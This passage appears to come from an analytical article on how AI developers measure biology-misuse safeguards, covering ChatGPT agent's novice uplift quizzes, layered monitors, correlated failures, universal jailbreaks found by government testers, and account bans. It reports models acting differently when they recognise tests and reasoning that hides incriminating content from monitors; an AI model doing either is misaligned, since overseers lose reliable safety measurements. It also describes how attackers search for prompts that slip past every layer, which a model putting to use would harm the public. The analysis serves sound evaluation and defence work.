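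Test awareness doesn't always make models more cautious. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strengthening test awareness could increase compliance even with harmful requests, while weakening it had different effects in different models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open models and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when a request was framed as hypothetical. On HarmBench, a general test of harmful requests, 21 of 140 framing effects were statistically significant, when about seven would be expected by chance at the 5 per cent threshold. However, a hypothetical frame changes the request as well as whether the model thinks it is being tested.

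The problem may grow with further training. Feng and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model, and found that it mentioned tests substantially more often after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. According to Bharadwaj's summary, the research company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety. Mentions may also become a less reliable sign of whether a model recognises a test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there.

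None of these results isolates biology refusals. Williams and colleagues did not include a biology refusal test in their comparison, and the experiments on open models used general collections of harmful requests. Researchers could study biology refusals directly by placing the same biology requests in realistic conversations and in a typical test format, then comparing the answers. If the model refused more often in the test format, its published biology scores would be too favourable. The gap between attack and production prompts could also be wider than it appears, because models may recognise constructed attacks more easily.

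### The ChatGPT agent novice study

OpenAI also tested whether ChatGPT agent helped people with no background in biology. After a trial run with experienced red-teamers from outside biosafety, a contractor recruited people trained in other STEM fields. Participants spent at least a day getting used to the agent and then took two 60-minute quizzes, one with the agent and one with search engines but no language model. Each quiz had 10 to 15 long-answer questions about producing the plant toxin abrin or the bacterial agent anthrax. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

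| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% (38 people) | 50.5% (48 people) | +5.8 (−3.2 to +14.8) |
| Anthrax | 37.8% (48 people) | 36.9% (33 people) | −0.9 (−13.1 to +11.3) |

The ranges in the last column are calculated from the confidence intervals OpenAI published for each group, assuming that different people took each quiz with and without the agent. The group sizes suggest that this assumption is correct, since 48 people took the anthrax quiz without the agent and 48, probably the same people, took the abrin quiz with it.

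OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, Cohen's *d* of 0.6. This measure divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of individual scores:

*d* = (mean with the agent − mean without it) / standard deviation

The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 23 points for abrin and 27 for anthrax, so the agent would have had to raise scores by about 14 and 16 points to produce an effect of 0.6 standard deviations. The observed effects were about 0.26 and −0.03. OpenAI tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6 and obtained *p*-values of 0.95 for abrin and 0.99 for anthrax. Values this close to 1 are evidence that the effect was smaller than 0.6, though borderline for abrin, but they don't show that it was zero. With groups of this size, an ordinary test would miss a true effect of 0.25 about two times in three. Detecting it four times in five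 would require about 200 people in each group.

A few people can also benefit a lot without changing the average much. Abrin scores varied about twice as much with the agent as without it, which could mean the agent helped only some participants. However, the people who used the agent for abrin seem to have varied just as much on the anthrax quiz, which they took without it, so they may have been a more mixed group.

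This result doesn't offset the 12.1 per cent failure rate on the specialists' prompts, because the novice study measured how much novices could learn in an hour, while the attack test measured how often the model broke its policy when specialists tried to make it. A model could give forbidden help without raising quiz scores if a search engine supplied the same facts, or if the novices didn't know what to ask.

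The novices also used a pre-release version of the product, presumably with its safeguards on. If their scores stayed low because the agent refused to help, the study shows only that those safeguards worked against novices. The specialists' prompts show that the model's own refusals could fail against more skilled people, and a novice could copy a method that one of them had published.

OpenAI nevertheless cites the study as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous information gradually over many sessions. Two one-hour quizzes are a weak test of that, since the company's own threat model involves weeks or months of effort. The threat model's most detailed scenario also concerns a respiratory virus, and neither quiz covered one. A closer test would give novices several weeks and let one group use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Comparing the groups would show how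 much the safeguards had kept novices from learning and how much the model couldn't have taught them anyway.

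## What the gap means when other safeguards surround the model

ChatGPT agent's model gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of the red-team prompts when OpenAI tested it alone. Users of the product might see fewer of those answers, because monitors around the model can block an answer after the model has written it. The reduction depends on how often the monitors fail on the same prompts as the model.

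### The two monitors around ChatGPT agent

OpenAI runs two monitors on all of ChatGPT agent's traffic. The first is a fast classifier that detects only whether content is about biology. If it is, the second monitor, a reasoning model, classifies the answer using OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and blocks it if it is too dangerous to show. The monitors check the user's message, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

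A monitor's recall is the share of target content that it flags. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Test material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Any biology | Prompts and answers representative of production traffic | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning monitor | Weaponization and dangerous dual-use help | Jailbreaks that an earlier version missed, and borderline cases | 0.838 | 0.647 |

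OpenAI favoured recall over precision in both monitors. It chose a threshold for the topical classifier that would catch at least 95 per cent of biology content. A false alarm by the classifier does little harm because it only sends a harmless conversation to the reasoning monitor, but a miss is more serious because the reasoning monitor never reads the conversation. False alarms by the reasoning monitor affect users, since it can block a legitimate answer.

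The two recall figures come from very different prompt distributions, so each layer has the same problem of comparing production prompts with attack prompts. The classifier's 0.960 is for ordinary traffic, and it might do worse on a conversation disguised as being about another subject. The reasoning monitor's 0.838 is for cases that OpenAI chose because they were hard, so the monitor may catch a larger share of typical dangerous answers.

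Precision depends even more on the mix, because false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when dangerous requests are rare. The share of answers blocked in ChatGPT that were harmless could therefore be much higher than the roughly one-third implied by the published precision of 0.647.

### How many unsafe answers could reach a user

Let *u* be the share of prompts to which the model gives an unsafe answer, and let *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> be the recalls of the two monitors. If all three layers fail independently, the share of prompts that end with an unsafe answer on the user's screen is:

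*u* × (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.121 × (1 − 0.960 × 0.838) = 0.024

On these assumptions, the monitors together catch about 80 per cent of the model's unsafe answers, and 2.4 per cent of the red-team prompts succeed. If the monitors instead fail on the same prompts as the model, 12.1 per cent still succeed.

Intermediate cases depend on the correlation *ρ* between the two kinds of failure. If *m* is the share of attack prompts on which the monitors would let a dangerous answer through (here 0.196), then:

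share shown = *um* + *ρ* √[ *u*(1 − *u*) *m*(1 − *m*) ]

| Correlation between model and monitor failures | Red-team prompts with an unsafe answer shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% |
| 0.75 (the maximum here) | 12.1% |

A moderate correlation of 0.4 triples the number of successful attacks without changing any layer's own score.

Switching on the monitors can also widen the gap between attack and production prompts. If the monitors caught 80 per cent of unsafe answers to both kinds of prompt, unsafe answers would reach the user on 2.4 per cent of red-team prompts and 0.6 per cent of production prompts, a ratio of about four, the same as for the model alone. If they caught only half of the unsafe answers to red-team prompts, the first figure would rise to 6.1 per cent and the ratio to ten. A reader who knows only the model's scores can't tell which case is closer to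 the truth.

### Why attacks make layers fail together

Ordinary mistakes may be spread fairly randomly across layers, but an attacker looks for prompts that get past all of them. If a prompt gets past the model but the monitor flags it, the attacker discards it and tries another. The model and the reasoning monitor are also both language models that follow OpenAI's biology policy, so a disguise that makes a request seem harmless to one may work on the other.

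There are also reasons to expect their failures to differ. The monitor can read the finished answer, so it may catch a disguised request that produces a plainly dangerous one. OpenAI also says it trains the GPT-5.6 models' biology safety separately from its classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". Layers that learned from the same examples in the same way would probably miss the same attacks. Training them separately should make an attack on one less likely to work on the next. OpenAI doesn't publish the correlation between the layers' failures, which would show how well this works.

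OpenAI's GPT-5.6 results allow a rough estimate for two checks within the monitoring system, one on the user's prompt and one on the model's answer. OpenAI doesn't define the overall recall it reports, but the figure is higher than the recall of either check alone, so a case probably counts as caught if either check flags it.

| Area | Recall, prompt check | Recall, answer check | Overall recall | Overall recall if misses were independent |
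|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

In biology, the system missed 5.2 per cent of the test cases, four times as many as if its prompt check and answer check had failed independently. When the prompt check missed a case, the answer check also missed it about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 10.3 per cent across all cases, a correlation of about 0.4. In cybersecurity the correlation was about 0.8, and the prompt check added almost nothing to the answer check. Both checks belong to the same system, so their mistakes are probably more closely linked than those of a monitor and a separately trained model. But the results show that assuming independence can produce an estimate far from the measured figure.

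The safety organisation FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of safeguards but not all. It judged the product more resilient to biological jailbreaks than comparable models, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still considered monitoring the reasoning more robust than monitoring the final answer alone, because the reasoning can reveal what the model is trying to do. That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, though largely in tests where it told the model to evade its monitors.

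### Biology tests of the whole system

The best direct evidence that the layers can fail on different prompts comes from GPT-5.5. OpenAI had expert red-teamers attack its biology safeguards using prompts and scoring rubrics for high-severity misuse, which came from both OpenAI and other experts. With sustained effort, the red-teamers got unsafe answers from the model, but the safety reasoning classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks. This classifier is the successor to ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor. The version OpenAI launched blocked all the high-severity jailbreaks the campaigns had found and verified.

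The second layer worked as OpenAI intended against those attacks. The result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole system, because OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the experts made or how the classifier handled lower-priority cases. Blocking every known jailbreak at launch is also an easier test than blocking a new one.

OpenAI added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. These can pause a suspect answer while the model is still writing it, until a separate check blocks or clears it.

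OpenAI reports that the GPT-5.6 monitors had an overall recall of 94.8 per cent on a mixture of real and synthetic biology cases. It also reports an early recall of 93.5 per cent on key prompts from red-teamers attempting six new tasks, which OpenAI designed to prepare for future models that might help create novel biological threats. Both figures are higher than ChatGPT agent's 83.8 per cent, but the test sets differ, so they don't show how much the monitors have improved.

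GPT-5.6 Sol and the GPT-6 models differ greatly in how often they fail on the severe biology attacks in OpenAI's fixed set. The next table shows how many unsafe answers would reach the user if the monitors caught 94.8 or 50 per cent of them. Neither rate was measured on these attacks.

| Model | Unsafe answers from the model alone | Shown at 94.8% recall | Shown at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.7% | 4.7% | 44.9% |
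| GPT-6 Luna | 27.0% | 1.4% | 13.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 18.7% | 1.0% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.8% | 0.1% | 0.9% |

On these attacks, Astra without any monitor would give fewer unsafe answers than GPT-5.6 Sol with a very good one. A robust model also limits the damage when a monitor performs worse than expected. If the monitor's recall fell from 94.8 to 50 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unsafe answers would rise by 40 percentage points and Astra's by less than one.

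OpenAI reports that, on SecureBio's BioTIER test, Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it was meant to refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 per cent of the benign requests, down from 99 per cent. Youden's *J*, the difference between the refusal rates on dangerous and benign requests, rose from 0.65 to 0.78, so Astra's safeguards are stricter and also better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

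Even so, Astra answered 17.1 per cent of the dangerous requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. If it had done as well on BioTIER as the model alone did on OpenAI's own severe and dual-use prompts, it would have scored about 98.8 per cent, 16 points higher than it did. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference must come from the prompts, the grading or the policy boundary. SecureBio has noted that a model's answers to such requests can vary in risk, so not all of the 17.1 per cent would have helped an attacker.

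### Expert and government testing

The specialist red-teamers who tested ChatGPT agent used a version of the product with early monitors in place. Any of their 16 highest-risk submissions that broke OpenAI's policy had therefore got past the early monitors as well as the model.

OpenAI also gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Over four rounds, the UK institute found seven universal attacks, which work on many different requests with little change. It found them on o3 and earlier safeguards, and they also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven. The attacks show that determined experts could find general ways past the safeguards, which would seem unlikely if one assumed independent failures. The institute's testers had more information than a real attacker would, so the number of attacks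 doesn't show how easily an outsider would find one.

Later government findings in the GPT-5.6 card concern cybersecurity. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and expects further testing to find more. In a rare comparison, OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from its own automated search with and without the surrounding safeguards. With blocking off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking on, it completed 10.0 per cent in the first internal campaign and none after further fixes. The safeguards stopped about 88 per cent of the successes before OpenAI had fixed anything in response to that attack. The result of zero after the fixes applies only to an attack OpenAI already knew about.

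Four private organisations also tested Astra. OpenAI says they found no jailbreaks that met its criteria, which consider how much forbidden help an attack obtains and whether the model remains capable under attack. These criteria are sensible for judging severity, but the result would leave out any less serious jailbreaks the testers found.

### Bans and the need for repeated help

An attacker who fails can try again, but each try may draw attention to the account. OpenAI argues that one unsafe answer matters less than a steady supply of them, because someone building a weapon would need help with many steps. A simple calculation shows when that argument holds. Suppose that each attempt has a chance *q* of getting an unsafe answer, and that each failed attempt has a chance *b* of leading to a ban. The chance of getting one unsafe answer before a ban is:

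*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*]

With *q* = 0.024, the independent estimate for ChatGPT agent, and an invented *b* of 0.05, the chance is 33 per cent. If the attacker needs five such answers from the same account, the chance falls to 0.33<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.4 per cent. But with a universal jailbreak that works 90 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all five is 97 per cent. OpenAI therefore has good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because a low average failure rate gives little protection if one attack works almost every time.

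OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of ChatGPT agent red-team traffic through the usual process. Every active red-teamer reached the queue for high-risk human review, and staff banned the accounts. People who spend whole days attacking a model are easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions a week. If an attack takes weeks or months to prepare, reviewers may still catch an account after its first unsafe answers get past the monitors.

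### How to read a model-only score

Developers can fairly say that a model's failure share measures only one of their safeguards. OpenAI describes the 12.1 per cent of cases the model failed as ones in which its other safeguards "are needed and play an active role". The model's score shows that other safeguards are needed, but only testing them on the same cases could show that they play an active role. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's monitors on different material, so the published figures don't show how many of the failed answers the monitors would have blocked.

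Critics can reply that the full system also needs testing on attacks its designers did not choose. The seven attacks found by the UK institute support the critics, as does Astra's lower score on SecureBio's prompts. The GPT-5.5 campaigns support the developers, because the classifier identified important attacks that had defeated the model. Neither side knows what share of new outside attacks get an unsafe biology answer through to the user when every safeguard is on and every attempt is counted, which would settle the matter for biology.

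An easier first step would be to run the monitors on all the unsafe answers the model gave in testing. Developers could then publish the monitors' recall separately for production and attack prompts, without revealing the answers. The test should include everything the user can see. OpenAI acknowledges that forbidden content could appear briefly in a summary of ChatGPT agent's reasoning even if the system blocks the final answer, although it considers such fragments unlikely to be detailed enough to cause harm.

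Full-system tests also need benign prompts, because each layer can add false refusals. If the model wrongly declines 2 per cent of harmless requests and a monitor blocks 3 per cent of the rest, about 5 per cent of harmless requests fail. OpenAI's monitors also deliberately restrict some dual-use help that the model would give, such as troubleshooting experiments with respiratory viruses. Measuring over-refusal in the model alone can therefore overstate how useful the product is to biologists, as the many refusals caused by filters in LatchBio's agent tests suggest.

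### GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model meant to refuse less

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is a version of GPT-5.5 with additional training for life-science research. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relies mainly on vetting who may use it. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, but no monitor blocks its answers in real time.

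| User | What the model will discuss | Real-time blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Account flagged as high risk, using Astra | Less dual-use biology than usual | Yes |
| Ordinary account | Dual-use biology at a safe, general level | Yes |
| Organisation in Trusted Access for Biology Research | Some higher-risk dual-use work | Yes, with looser limits |
| Approved GPT-Rosalind-5.5 customer | Sophisticated biology, but not weaponization | No |

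To qualify, an organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper safety oversight and can control who uses the model. OpenAI checks the identity of non-government applicants and has a separate route for government bodies working on biosecurity and public health. Once an organisation has access, OpenAI monitors for misuse and can restrict or withdraw that access.

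A low refusal rate would therefore be a sign that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is working as intended. If it refused all 249 requests in BioTIER's highest-risk tier and answered all 149 in the dual-use tier, its score on the combined tiers would be 63 per cent, slightly below GPT-5.6 Sol's. Under SecureBio's policy, both the refusals and the answers would be correct for a verified researcher, but the same score from a public model would mean that anyone could get the dual-use answers.

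The risk then depends on factors no set of prompts can measure, such as whether OpenAI approves the wrong organisation, an employee misuses the model, or someone steals an account. OpenAI requires customers to limit access to people who need it and to guard against insider misuse. Because no monitor blocks answers in real time, the model's refusal of weaponization requests would be the only safeguard against an intruder with a stolen account until someone noticed the misuse.
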